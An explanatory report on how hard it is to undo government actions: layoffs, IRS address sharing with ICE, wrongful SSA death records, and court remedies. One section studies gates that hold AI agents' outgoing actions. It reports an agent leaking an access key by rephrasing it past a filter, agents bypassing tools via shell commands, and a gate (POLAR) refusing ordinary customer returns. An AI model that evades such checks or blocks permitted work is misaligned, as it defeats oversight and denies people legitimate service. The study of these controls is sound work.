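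In its October order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted an appeals court's view that it was "obvious" that back pay was far from an adequate remedy, because it cannot make up for gaps in health insurance and childcare. An employee who has sold her home because she expected to lose her income does not get the home back when her salary arrives. One federal employee had received a kidney transplant days before the shutdown, and his medication would have cost more than $9,000 a month without insurance. He had not lost his coverage, but he told the court that any gap would put his life at risk.

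The government replied that losing a job is generally not an irreparable harm. It had some support for this, since the Supreme Court refused in 1974 to block one employee's dismissal merely because she would temporarily lose income. The district court considered mass layoffs during a shutdown different. It reached this view early in the case, largely on the basis of the employees' own statements, and a full trial might have produced more detailed evidence. The argument about health insurance is still hard to dispute, because a payment in December cannot provide medicine that someone needed in October.

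Distress is also difficult to repair, and it can begin before anyone loses pay. Some employees had received one layoff notice earlier in the year, returned to work, and then received another. One had a seizure, which she attributed to stress, while on leave before the first round of layoffs. A retraction can end the uncertainty, but after several reversals an employee may no longer believe her job is safe and may look for another, even though the agency wants to keep her.

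Back pay also goes only to the employees. Maggie Heilman complained to the Office for Civil Rights in 2024 that a school had denied her daughter, who has Down syndrome, an appropriate education. The office opened an investigation that October, but the staff cuts repeatedly disrupted it. When the department recalled its investigators in December 2025, her daughter had spent over a year more at school and the case was still undecided.

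## What happens after a dataset has been handed to another agency?

Sharing a dataset is even harder to reverse than sending a notice or a payment. An agency that returns a mistaken file may still have copies of the data, whereas a bank that returns a mistaken payment no longer has the money. The sender usually cannot see the agency's copies and has to rely on what the agency tells it.

### Where the copies go

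Suppose that the agency in the dismissal example sends its 1,000 names to a pension fund on Monday and asks the fund on Thursday to delete them. By then the fund may have:

- the original file and the table into which it loaded the names
- backups from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday night
- a new table that combines the names with its own records
- letters it has sent to employees because of the list
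- staff who have read the list and remember a colleague's name

Deleting the sending agency's own copy does not undo the transfer. The transfer fails two of the three conditions for exact restoration, because an outsider has received the data and the sending agency needs that outsider's help to remove it.

The fund can delete the file and the table within minutes. Backups take longer because each one usually contains the whole database, and the fund cannot easily remove 1,000 rows from it. Most organisations wait for old backups to expire. If the fund restores one before then, the names return, so it needs a standing instruction to delete them again after any restoration.

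Derived tables are easy to overlook. Lomet and colleagues' software can trace which transactions read a bad value, but only inside one database, so it cannot follow a spreadsheet that someone exported and e-mailed. Some derived data is harmless. If the fund used the list to raise its forecast of early pensions by 2%, the forecast reveals almost nothing about any one employee. But a mark reading "early pension expected" beside an employee's name reveals nearly as much as the list did.

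### Corrections, certificates, quarantine and bans

The agency can ask the fund for four kinds of compensation, and each leaves different evidence:

| Measure | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Correction notice | That the recipient received the right data | That the recipient corrected its derived tables and decisions |
| Certificate of deletion | That a named person declared the data deleted | That no other copy exists |
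| Quarantine | Who has opened the stored file since the recipient locked it | What people copied or learned before that |
| Ban on use | That the recipient knows it may not use the data | That a later decision did not rely on it |

A correction notice helps if the data is wrong. If the data is accurate but the sending agency had no right to share it, the recipient has to delete or lock it instead.

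A certificate of deletion is only as reliable as the recipient's search for copies. In March 2018, Facebook said it had received reports that a researcher and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had not deleted all the user data they had certified as destroyed. A useful certificate lists the systems searched, the date the last backup expires, the derived tables and everyone who had access. An auditor can check those details but cannot rule out a copy on a private memory stick.

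If the recipient quarantines the data, it can still find out whom the data concerned and correct any decisions about them. Deleting everything immediately would destroy that evidence. However, a quarantined file can still leak, and a later manager can unlock it.

It is hard to check whether a recipient has obeyed a ban on using a file when it could have found the same fact elsewhere. An officer who visits the right address may have taken it from the forbidden file or from a driving licence. The recipient can show which source he used only if, before the visit, it recorded the source and date of each address.

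### The tax addresses

In February 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency, asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, to help it locate about 700,000 people under final orders to leave the country. US law keeps taxpayers' addresses confidential. One exception lets the IRS give information to officials "personally and directly engaged" in a criminal investigation, if their agency's request includes the taxpayer's name and address and a specific reason.

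The two agencies signed an agreement on such requests in April. *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent* (Talwani, 2026), a federal court order, describes the three requests that followed. The exact number of addresses comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

| Date of request | People it covered | Response |
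|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2025 | 7,615,279, "the full alien population" | The IRS rejected it two days later |
| 24 June 2025 | About 7.3 million | IRS staff found it deficient |
| 27 June 2025 | About 1.28 million | The IRS sent 47,289 addresses on 7 August |

The third request was too large to process by hand, so the IRS wrote a program. If ICE had supplied a taxpayer number, the program checked the number and name against tax records but not the address. It required only that the address field contain a five- or nine-digit number, which it treated as a postal code. *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), gives examples of entries that passed, including one of the form "no address provided" followed by 99999 and another with a five-digit house number but no postal code. If ICE had not supplied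 a taxpayer number, the program compared addresses so strictly that it treated "Avenue" and "Ave" as different.

TIGTA raised the problem with the IRS in November and December 2025. The IRS then reviewed the data by hand and confirmed the problem. It notified Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, on 23 January 2026, more than five months after the transfer. The IRS estimated that ICE's address information had been incomplete or insufficient for less than 5% of the 47,289 people, or fewer than about 2,400.

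Law & Crime's *IRS violated internal rules over 42,000 times by giving ICE taxpayer information* reports a much higher number from Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, a federal judge in Washington, who found that the IRS had broken the law approximately 42,695 times. She counted one violation for each address that the IRS released by matching taxpayer numbers without confirming that ICE had supplied the taxpayer's address. In January the Treasury had asked for "appropriate disposal" only of data released on incomplete or insufficient addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Mistakenly Shares Data on Thousands of Immigrants With ICE*. Even if Homeland Security had complied fully, ICE would have kept about 40,000 addresses that the judge considered unlawfully disclosed.

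One ICE unit had also compared the addresses with ICE's own list and identified about 33,000 "updated addresses", which Talwani understood to mean addresses that differed from ICE's records. The unit made the data available to a second team. An official stated in a declaration that nobody had loaded the data into ICE's main databases, and that it was on the government computer of a "lead architect", the only person who then had access. Talwani noted that the official did not name the architect or say whether this person was an employee or a contractor.

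The 33,000 updated addresses are a derived dataset. If ICE deleted the original file but kept the updated addresses, it would still have most of what the IRS had sent. If it deleted those addresses too and kept only a note that its own address for someone was out of date, it would still have a fact from that person's tax records.

### What the judges ordered about the data ICE already had

Kollar-Kotelly had first ruled on the disclosure in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Her order of 21 November 2025 prohibited further disclosures that did not strictly comply with the law. ICE already had a copy of the data but was not a party to the case, so the order addressed that copy through the IRS and the Treasury Secretary. The IRS had to tell ICE in writing that the disclosure had been unlawful. The Treasury Secretary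 had to notify Homeland Security that he would require ICE to restrict access to the data and, "upon completion of use", return it or make it undisclosable.

That wording comes from the tax code and presupposes that the recipient was entitled to the data. The wording sets no deletion date, and a recipient that is still using a file can keep it.

For future requests, the order requires the IRS to notify the court and the plaintiffs at least 72 hours before making any disclosure it considers lawful. The notice must state how many people the disclosure would affect and which officials are working on the investigation, so the plaintiffs can object while the data is still at the IRS.

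The Massachusetts plaintiffs had also sued ICE, so on 5 February 2026 Talwani prohibited ICE and Homeland Security from "inspecting, viewing, using, copying, distributing, relying on, or otherwise acting upon" the data. She also required ICE to give a copy of the order to the person whose computer contained the data. She did not order ICE to delete anything. A freeze suited a preliminary order better than deletion because a court can lift a freeze if the government wins. A freeze also preserves evidence of whose addresses ICE received.

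The ban's weakness is that outsiders know about the data mainly from the government's own statements. The IRS told TIGTA that Homeland Security and ICE have confirmed they will not use the data while the lawsuits continue. TIGTA also found that security problems that a 2023 IRS review of ICE had identified were still unresolved when the data was transferred. ICE did not submit a plan to fix them until July 2025, and the plan had no completion date.

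The government maintains that the law permits the sharing. On 24 February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the April agreement itself, holding that the law lets the IRS disclose addresses in response to a proper request. On 8 September the same court upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order because the matching procedure did not meet the conditions for such a request. The rulings are compatible because the first concerned the agreement's text and the second what the IRS had done. The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026) reported that the judges considered it most egregious that the procedure did not even require ICE to provide a real address. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reported that they defended the advance notice by saying that unlawful disclosures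 would "likely be difficult or impossible to remedy".

Talwani's ban on use is still under appeal. In August 2026 the government argued that the disclosure was lawful and that the community organisations had no standing to sue (Shaw, 2026, *Gov Urges 1st Circuit to Lift Block on IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). The appeals court in Boston heard the case on 7 October. The judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading could let it target nearly anyone's tax returns (Manganis, 2026, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*).

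The office of Senator Alex Padilla, who opposes the sharing, calls the case under appeal the only one in which a court has barred ICE from using taxpayer data it already has, according to FedScoop's *Democrats urge appeals court to keep block on ICE*. If the government wins the appeal, the Washington order will still restrain the IRS, but that order does not directly ban ICE from using the existing file.

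### Living people in the death records

The Social Security Administration, which pays US public pensions, records deaths by Social Security number. It supplies death data to other federal agencies so they can stop benefits. The Commerce Department sells a more limited version, with regular updates, to approved subscribers such as banks, insurers and credit bureaus. A credit bureau may then pass the information to a lender that has never received the file.

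Living people usually enter these records by accident. In March 2025 the SSA said that it received more than 3 million death reports a year and that less than a third of 1% were wrong. That could still mean close to 10,000 people a year.

Ned Johnson, an 82-year-old in Seattle, was one of the people the SSA wrongly recorded as dead. The Seattle Times reported in March 2025 that his bank had taken $5,201 out of his account to return benefits paid after his supposed death. His health coverage stopped, and his credit record listed him as deceased. The SSA could correct its own record once he proved he was alive, but the bank, the insurer and the credit bureau each had to correct theirs too.

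In April 2025 The New York Times reported that the SSA had deliberately entered more than 6,000 living immigrants in its death records. The government had revoked their temporary permission to stay and wanted to make it hard for them to work or use a bank, so that they would leave. A bank's software would treat these entries as real deaths, just as it would if they were clerical errors, and might freeze the accounts.

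Someone the SSA has wrongly listed as dead can take identification to a local office. The SSA can then correct her record and give her a letter to show to banks and other organisations. She has to notify them herself, though, and she may not know which ones received the error. The SSA's updates to subscribers also include deletions, which should remove her from their copies. But a subscriber that loads only the new deaths, or has already copied her date of death into a customer file, will still list her as dead.

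Restoring the source record does not reverse what happened while it was wrong. If a tenant's bank returned her rent payment on the 1st and the Social Security Administration corrects her record on the 10th, she may still owe a late fee. An employer that withdrew a job offer may have hired someone else by then.

The lawsuits over tax addresses do not settle the dispute about the death records. The Massachusetts case includes the SSA, but it concerns address sharing with ICE. In January 2026 Talwani declined to restrict the SSA for the time being, because there was not enough evidence that it had shared tax information with ICE or was likely to.

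### Answering questions instead of sending a file

An agency can avoid most of these copies by keeping the dataset and letting others use it in a limited way:

| Design | What the recipient receives | What the owner can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Single queries | One answer at a time | All later answers |
| Analysis inside the owner's system | Results that the owner has checked | Further analyses and unreleased results |
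| Access that expires | A view of the records for a limited time | Viewing after the expiry |
| Encrypted file with a key the owner controls | Unreadable data until the owner allows decryption | Reading of any record not yet decrypted |

The SSA already answers single queries for approved financial companies. With the customer's consent, a company submits a name, date of birth and Social Security number, and the service reports whether they match SSA records and whether the SSA has recorded a death. Once the SSA corrects a mistaken death record, the next query can return the right answer without anyone tracking down old copies. But if the company had already refused a loan because of the mistake, the refusal stands until someone reviews it.

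Even a single answer discloses information. If the IRS confirmed a person's address to ICE, ICE would know where to look for her, even if its access ended a minute later. Answers that are harmless individually can also be revealing together. Suppose a service confirms only whether someone's postal code is above or below a given number. Each answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so 16 questions are enough to find one code among 40,000.

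Analysis inside the owner's system suits questions about groups. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for health research, lets researchers write programs using dummy data, then runs them on real patient records without giving the researchers a copy. Staff check the results before release and have to compare each one with earlier results, because two totals together can reveal one person's data. For example, if 50 employees earn $3,000,000 in total and the same group without Anna earns $2,930,000, Anna earns $70,000.

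This design works less well when an investigator needs facts about a named person, but she can still view the record while its owner keeps control of it. ICE's plan of July 2025 described a similar arrangement. According to TIGTA, ICE said it had told staff not to receive tax information directly, but to view it through federal prosecutors' offices or work jointly with an IRS investigator. TIGTA could not verify that staff did this, and the following month ICE received the addresses as a file.

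Access that expires limits how long someone can view the records, but she can still remember what she saw, photograph the screen or write down an address. Expiring access works best if each user can open only the records she needs and the owner logs every record opened. After a mistake, the owner can then list the records that somebody saw instead of assuming that all of them are compromised.

Encryption can extend the owner's control to files outside its system. The owner encrypts the dataset, sends it, and keeps the key in a service it controls. To read a record, the recipient's software must request decryption from that service. If the owner disables or destroys the key, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including copies in backups the owner doesn't know about.

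Revoking a decryption key does not protect data the recipient has already been able to read. If the recipient's software decrypted the whole file on the first day and saved the result in an ordinary table, the table can be read without the key. If the owner sent the key with the file, the recipient can keep a copy of it. Revoking the key after an official has opened 200 of 47,289 records therefore protects at most the other 47,089. Separate keys for separate records let the owner withdraw access to some records without blocking the rest.

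Even quantum cryptography has a similar limit. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2020) describes how a recipient can prove that she has destroyed an encrypted message, but she has to destroy it before she obtains the key. The proof relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state.

These designs require the owner's system to be available whenever the recipient needs an answer. They also show the owner whom the recipient is asking about, which can itself compromise an investigation. The designs need limits on volume as well. A service that answered ten questions a second without further checks could process ICE's 1.28 million names in about a day and a half, and ICE could save the answers in its own table. At 500 questions a day, the same request would take seven years, and the IRS could stop answering after the first bad question.

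## Can AI agents be made to wait before they act on the outside world?

The designer of the dismissal job could list its steps in advance and put the notices last. This is harder with an AI agent, which usually chooses each step after reading the result of the previous one. If the agency asked it to prepare the same 1,000 dismissals twice, it might take the employees' addresses from the agency's files the first time and send their names to an outside address service the second.

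Researchers have built systems that hold back an agent's messages and payments regardless of the order in which it works. These systems can work reliably if every outgoing action passes through them and someone has correctly labelled each tool the agent can use. They do not detect a wrong decision unless someone adds a check for it.

### What restoring an agent leaves in place

Many agent programs save checkpoints so they can resume after a failure. A checkpoint contains the agent's memory, such as its instructions and the results it has received so far. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes this memory, which software can always roll back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. An agent restored to a point before it sent a message may send it again, because its memory no longer contains the first attempt.

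A more capable model would not make the outside world easier to restore, so Zhai and colleagues conclude that the solution is to change the tools and the workflow. Developers can add a way to cancel each action, or leave irreversible steps until late in the workflow.

Supplying a compensation for every step, as in a saga, is also harder for an agent than for a fixed process. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that a developer writing the recovery code by hand would have to anticipate every path the agent might take.

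### How Atomix holds a call

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Each tool gets an adapter, a short piece of code that intercepts the agent's calls. The adapter identifies the records that a call affects, gives the call an idempotency key and assigns its effect to a class:

| Class | Example | When the tool runs | What Atomix does if the transaction aborts |
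|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | At the commit | Discards the waiting call |
| Reversible | Reserving a hotel room | Immediately | Cancels the reservation |
| Irreversible | Sending an e-mail | At the commit | Discards the waiting call |

Suppose an agent books a trip and then e-mails a confirmation to the traveller:

1. The agent reserves a flight, a hotel room and a car. The adapters make these reservations immediately and return the real confirmations.
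2. The agent calls the e-mail tool. The adapter stores the call and tells the agent only that the message is in a queue.
3. When every call has returned, the program that runs the agent seals the transaction. If the agent then tries to add another action, Atomix aborts the transaction.
4. Atomix waits until earlier work on the same reservations has finished. It also checks whether anything the agent read has changed in the meantime, and if so, it aborts and tries again.
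5. Atomix runs a further check if the operator has supplied one.
6. Atomix commits the transaction, which makes the reservations final and sends the e-mail.

If the car reservation fails, Atomix cancels the flight and the hotel in reverse order and discards the e-mail.

Sealing ensures that the checks cover everything the agent is about to do. The check for changes in step 4 matters when several agents share records. For example, one agent may cancel an order while another changes its delivery address. In a simulation with four agents working on the same orders, unprotected agents produced about five such conflicts per run, while with Atomix there were none in 100 runs.

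Atomix lets some effects reach the outside world before the commit. The hotel learns of the reservation at step 1, so the reservation can be undone only because the hotel accepts cancellations. While a call is held, the agent has to continue without its real result. This is no problem for most e-mails, but if a later step needs a payment's reference number, the designer has to put that step in a new transaction.

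The commit triggers the release, so Atomix has no waiting period in which a person could look for mistakes. An agency would have to add one, for example by making the check in step 5 wait for a reviewer.

### Blocked e-mails and broken tools

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate with a workflow that sent real e-mails to a test server. They interrupted the workflow in five ways, including a failed tool, a timeout and a rejection by the operator's check, and ran each 100 times. The gate was meant to block the e-mail in all 500 of these trials and let it through in another 500.

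| Method | E-mails wrongly sent, of 500 | Valid e-mails sent, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 500 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and running again | 200 | 500 |
| Compensating afterwards | 400 | 500 |
| No protection | 500 | 500 |

Atomix had no failures in 500 trials, so the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate extends up to 0.74%. Two other methods also let nothing through, but only after the researchers wrote special code for the e-mail tool. They counted 30 to 50 lines of such code per tool, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter. Atomix's advantage over those methods is therefore convenience, which matters when an agent has dozens of tools.

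Another set of tests measured how often agents completed their tasks when tools kept failing. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no duplicate or unfinished effects behind. The agents worked on simulated customer service for a shop, on copies of websites and on a desktop computer. In the harshest setting, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault:

| Task and model | Atomix | Checkpoint replay | Locks, log and rollback | No protection |
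|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, GPT-4.1 | 57% | 53% | 3% | 0% |
| Websites, GPT-5 | 57% | 53% | 48% | 3% |
| Desktop, Claude Sonnet 4 | 37% | 37% | 32% | 0% |

Every method except Atomix and checkpoint replay succeeded in 0% to 7% of the customer-service tasks. Atomix and checkpoint replay differed by one task out of 30, a statistical tie, and they also tied in a larger run of 114 trials with fewer faults. Atomix's lead over the other methods depends on the setting. The method with locks, a log and rollback nearly matched it on website and desktop tasks. When faults on the customer-service tasks came in bursts, unprotected agents succeeded in 60% of tasks and agents using Atomix in 67%.

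In these figures, Atomix and checkpoint replay differ mainly in the external effects they allow. Checkpoint replay resent e-mails in 200 of the 500 trials that should have produced none. The figures do not show that Atomix makes agents much better at finishing their work than checkpoint replay does.

The models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025. Newer ones would probably complete more tasks, but the result for blocked e-mails should depend little on the model because the adapter holds the message.

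### Judging the whole task

Atomix normally groups one phase of an agent's work into a transaction. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) groups the whole task, because some dangers become visible only across several steps. In its example, an agent investigating a computer failure reads a log that happens to contain a secret access key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but the message may disclose the key.

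A filter that searches outgoing messages for the key will miss it if the agent has rephrased or encoded it. Cordon instead records where each piece of text came from, so it can trace the message to the summary and the summary to the log. A public authority could face the same problem if an agent read a claimant's medical report, summarised it in an internal note and then used the note in a letter to her employer.

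While the agent works, Cordon writes its file changes to a private copy and puts its outgoing actions in an outbox. Each outbox entry records the recipient, the content, the sources and whether anyone has approved it. At the end of the task, Cordon checks all the file changes and actions together against its rules, then either saves the files and releases the actions or discards both. When a rule requires approval, each approval covers only one action to one recipient within a set period.

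After a crash, Cordon is more cautious than an ordinary relay about sending something twice. It resends a message only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not complete, and otherwise leaves the case for someone to examine. This suits payments better than notices that start an appeal period.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The workflows included sending out secret data, changing sensitive settings and deleting large numbers of files. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred in all 45. Existing kinds of defence prevented it in 14, detected it too late in five and missed it in 26, while Cordon prevented it in all 45.

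The figure of 14 is the total for simplified versions of nine kinds of defence, such as prompt filters, sandboxes and monitors, each tested on five workflows. An organisation that combined several of them might have stopped more. Chen and colleagues designed the workflows largely around the risks that Cordon's rules cover, so Cordon's perfect score is less surprising than it looks. An independent test with unfamiliar risks would be stronger evidence.

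Cordon's effect on ordinary tasks also matters, because a system that blocked everything would have stopped all 45 too. On a customer-service benchmark, agents succeeded in 87.5% of tasks without Cordon and 90% with it. On a set of command-line tasks, they succeeded every time with and without it. When Chen and colleagues approved every risky action, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26. An official who had to read and think about each message would add far more than five seconds.

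### Cleaning up afterwards or refusing in advance

Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) lets the agent act immediately and deals with failures afterward. It logs every tool call. After a failure, it retries the call, then looks for an alternative tool, and if neither works, it reverses the completed calls, starting with the most recent. It finds the reversing tool, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", in the developer's settings or the tool's published description. If neither contains one, it uses a language model to identify it.

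Perera and colleagues tested this with a booking for three people in which the third flight always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs. An agent without RAC failed all three, even when instructed to recover from failures. With the more advanced GPT-5.4, RAC and all the alternatives failed every time. Three runs are too few to rank the models, but the result is a reason not to rely on a stronger model to undo its own actions.

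This method suits flights because the airline offers a cancellation, but it does not suit dismissal notices, for which the only available compensation is another letter. RAC also reacts only to failures, and a notice sent to the wrong employee is not a technical failure. RAC would do nothing unless the developer had written a check for that mistake.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Before the agent makes a call that would change something, POLAR searches a handwritten catalogue for actions that could undo it. It scores the best available way to undo the call from 0 to 1, with deductions for losses such as a cancellation fee, and blocks the call if the score is below 0.80. An action that the catalogue lists as having an external effect scores 0.

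In tests of six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks, POLAR improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. The score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose from 0.35 to 0.46 on airline tasks, but that of the larger gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on retail tasks. In retail tasks, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which are ordinary customer requests.

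Even the improvements may have little to do with reversibility, because POLAR may have helped weak models mainly by stopping them from changing things. In one airline test, the researchers removed every way of undoing a change from POLAR's catalogue, so it refused nearly all changes. The score rose by 0.087, about as much as the 0.080 it gained with the full catalogue.

A public authority cannot use a rule that refuses every irreversible action, because sending notices and payments is part of its work. It needs to send correct notices after someone has checked them, which a hold allows. POLAR has a mode that asks the user for confirmation, but Kang and colleagues withheld that mode's results because their records were inconsistent.

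### Who decides what counts as irreversible?

Atomix holds an e-mail only if its adapter labels e-mail as irreversible. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabeled the e-mail tool, 300 of the 500 messages that should not have been sent went out. Adapters must also identify the records that a call affects. In a separate test, descriptions of these records that were too narrow led to conflicts in 66 of 200 trials. Overly broad descriptions caused no conflicts, but they can make agents wait unnecessarily.

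Experts disagree on the labels even for common actions. Atomix treats a sent e-mail as irreversible, but Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can send a correction. If an agency used their label in a system that runs compensable actions immediately, its agent could send a dismissal notice before anyone had checked it.

Payments can also end up in the wrong class. Atomix has an optional class for requests whose provider recognises duplicates, such as some payment requests, and runs them immediately. Recognising duplicates does not recover a payment sent to the wrong person, so an agency should label these payment requests irreversible.

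Waghmare and Sufi, whose test for exact restoration appeared earlier, also compiled a registry of 536 tools for AI agents. The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software.

| Class | Meaning | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The tool changes nothing | 333 |
| R1 | The operator can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 |
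| R2 | A further action can offset the change at a known cost | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person or an unpredictable effort | 39 |
| R4 | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | 115 |

The least reversible class contains 21% of all the tools and 57% of those that change anything. These percentages are based on draft labels that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with the help of AI, so they don't measure how often agents do irreversible things.

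Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the draft for 75, were stricter for 67 and were more lenient for six. These figures are a poor guide to the registry's overall error rate, because the sample deliberately included every tool from the small classes R1 and R2, where disagreement is likely, and because Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed. Still, the draft had put 31 of the sampled tools in R1, and Sufi put only two there. Part of the disagreement concerned whether to count the notifications that a change may trigger.

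The tools' own descriptions are not a safe substitute. MCP lets developers attach hints to a tool, for example that it only reads data. Waghmare and Sufi found that these hints differed from their registry for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Ten tools in the least reversible class were marked read-only, so a gate that relied on the hints would have let them run without asking for confirmation.

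Sometimes no single label is right for an action, because whether it can be undone depends on the software. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the browser tab and then tried to recover the text. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In a more elaborate editor, the text was lost in all three browsers. An agent that closes a tab may therefore destroy a colleague's draft, depending on the browser and the editor.

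When in doubt, an agency should choose the stricter label, because a harmful action may be impossible to undo, while holding a harmless one only causes a delay. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier follows this principle by putting unknown tools in R4. By contrast, RAC assumes that a tool has no side effects if it cannot find a compensation. E-mail tools rarely have an "unsend" counterpart, so RAC could treat the tool that most needs control as harmless.

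Strict labels can lead to frequent approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their gate to records of 1,209 ordinary runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counted 1,904 points where it would have required approval. At least one such point occurred in 651 (85%) of the 770 runs in which the agent had completed its task. At that rate, people may soon approve requests by reflex. An agency can reduce the number of requests by collecting an agent's outgoing actions and presenting them together at the end, as Cordon's outbox would allow.

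After an agent has read confidential data, even a request for a web page can disclose some of it, for example in the page's address. The address check in the dismissal example is a disclosure of this kind. In the same study, Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 recorded attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A gate that required approval only before changes would have covered 18 of them. Their gate also treated web requests as possible disclosures once the agent had read data, and required approval for them. It covered all 29 attacks and needed only nine more approvals across the ordinary runs.

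### Effects that never reach the gate

A gate can hold only the actions that pass through it. An agent that can run commands may be able to send an e-mail without using the e-mail tool. Cordon therefore runs commands in a closed environment with no network access by default. If a tool cannot describe its effects, Cordon either rejects it or records that it has crossed the boundary.

The simplest precaution for an agency is not to give the agent the passwords for the mail server and the bank. The agent can then only write rows to the outbox, and a separate relay with the passwords sends them. Mohammadi and colleagues also recommend giving agents no more access than they need. They call the outbox the closest existing equivalent to their gate for irreversible actions.

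Tools that look harmless can have other, hidden effects. If an agency labelled "close account" as reversible, Atomix would run the call immediately and trigger an automatic alert to the employee's phone. The adapter would not detect the alert.

Database changes can reach the outside world in a similar way, because Atomix normally treats them as reversible and makes them before the commit. If the agent was still working at 23:00, the nightly export would include any marks the agent had already made in the personnel records. The agency could prevent this by labelling the marks as bufferable, so they enter the database only when the transaction commits.

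### Holding a decision that may be wrong

A gate can work correctly and still let a wrong action through. Mohammadi and colleagues gave Atomix 22 actions that were technically correct but broke the rules of the task, and it committed all 22. After they added a check for those rules, it committed none.

Such a check works only for mistakes that somebody has foreseen, such as a batch of dismissals that includes legally protected employees. Cordon's rules have the same limit. They can stop a letter that discloses medical data but cannot determine whether the recipient should lose her job.

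The published tests also provide little evidence of how often an agent would make such mistakes in a benefits or personnel office. Their tasks come mainly from shops, airlines, software teams and general office work, where the agent can often look up the right answer. But a decision to stop someone's benefit may depend on a disputed fact or on how an official interprets the law.

A gate does make the mistake easier for a person to catch. Once the agent has finished and the transaction is sealed, a reviewer can see every notice, payment and data transfer together before any held item is sent. The agent cannot add to the list while she reads it. If her approval applies only to particular notices, as in Cordon, it cannot be used to release others.

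She still needs enough time and an independent source of information, as she would with a conventional job. If she approves the list with its 400 mistakes, Atomix sends the notices one after another. If the mail server fails permanently after the 300th, Atomix records which notices were sent. The agency can then cancel the other 700, but about 120 of the first 300 recipients will already have been dismissed by mistake.

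## What can a court still order once the first effect has happened?

If an official approves a list containing 400 mistakes, the next person who can stop its use may be a judge. People usually sue only after they receive a notice or a payment fails to arrive, so a court rarely sees a case before the first external effect. The court cannot return everyone to their earlier situation, but it can often stop the remaining steps and order compensation for those already taken.

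### Temporary orders, irreparable harm and mootness

A lawsuit can last for years, so a US judge can issue a temporary order long before deciding who is right. A temporary restraining order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for the same period. A preliminary injunction can last until the case ends. A stay suspends a decision by an agency or another court.

The party asking for such an order generally has to show that it will probably win and that without the order it would suffer irreparable harm, meaning a loss that a later judgment could not remedy, such as missed medical treatment. The judge also considers how the order would affect the other side and the public.

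A temporary order can require an agency to reverse an action it has already taken. In March 2025, a federal board that hears employees' complaints ordered the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to return nearly 6,000 dismissed workers to their jobs for 45 days while an investigation continued, according to MPR News' *Nearly 6,000 USDA workers fired by Trump ordered back to work* (2025).

The government can also argue that a case is moot because a court order can no longer help the person who sued. It has made this argument both when an effect seemed impossible to undo and when it claimed to have already undone the effect, as in the shutdown lawsuit.

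### Tapes that the tax agency had already received

In the 1980s the IRS was investigating the tax returns of L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of the Church of Scientology, and wanted two tapes of conversations between church officials and their lawyers. A federal judge ordered the clerk of a Los Angeles court, who had the tapes, to hand them over. The church appealed but could not get a stay, so the IRS received copies while the appeal was pending. The appeals court then dismissed the appeal as moot.

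In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the church's appeal was not moot, because a court could still grant a partial remedy. Justice John Paul Stevens conceded that no court could withdraw what IRS agents had learned from the tapes. But the IRS continued to injure the church's privacy as long as it kept the copies, and a court could order it to return or destroy them. The Court did not decide whether the IRS had been entitled to the tapes.

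The church also wanted a ban on any future use of the information. Stevens agreed that this would come closer to restoring the earlier situation. But he noted that a ban might amount to advice on a hypothetical question, which federal courts may not give, because nobody knew whether the IRS would ever use the information. This objection seems weaker for the tax addresses that the IRS sent to ICE, because ICE had asked for them so it could find people.

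### Grants that the government might not get back

The difficulty of undoing an effect can also help the government. In February 2025 the Education Department began cancelling teacher-training grants, eventually keeping only five of 109. Eight states sued, and on 10 March a federal judge temporarily ordered the department to restore the grants in those states and pay what it owed under them. On 4 April the U.S. Supreme Court suspended that order by five votes to four in *Department of Education v. California* (2025).

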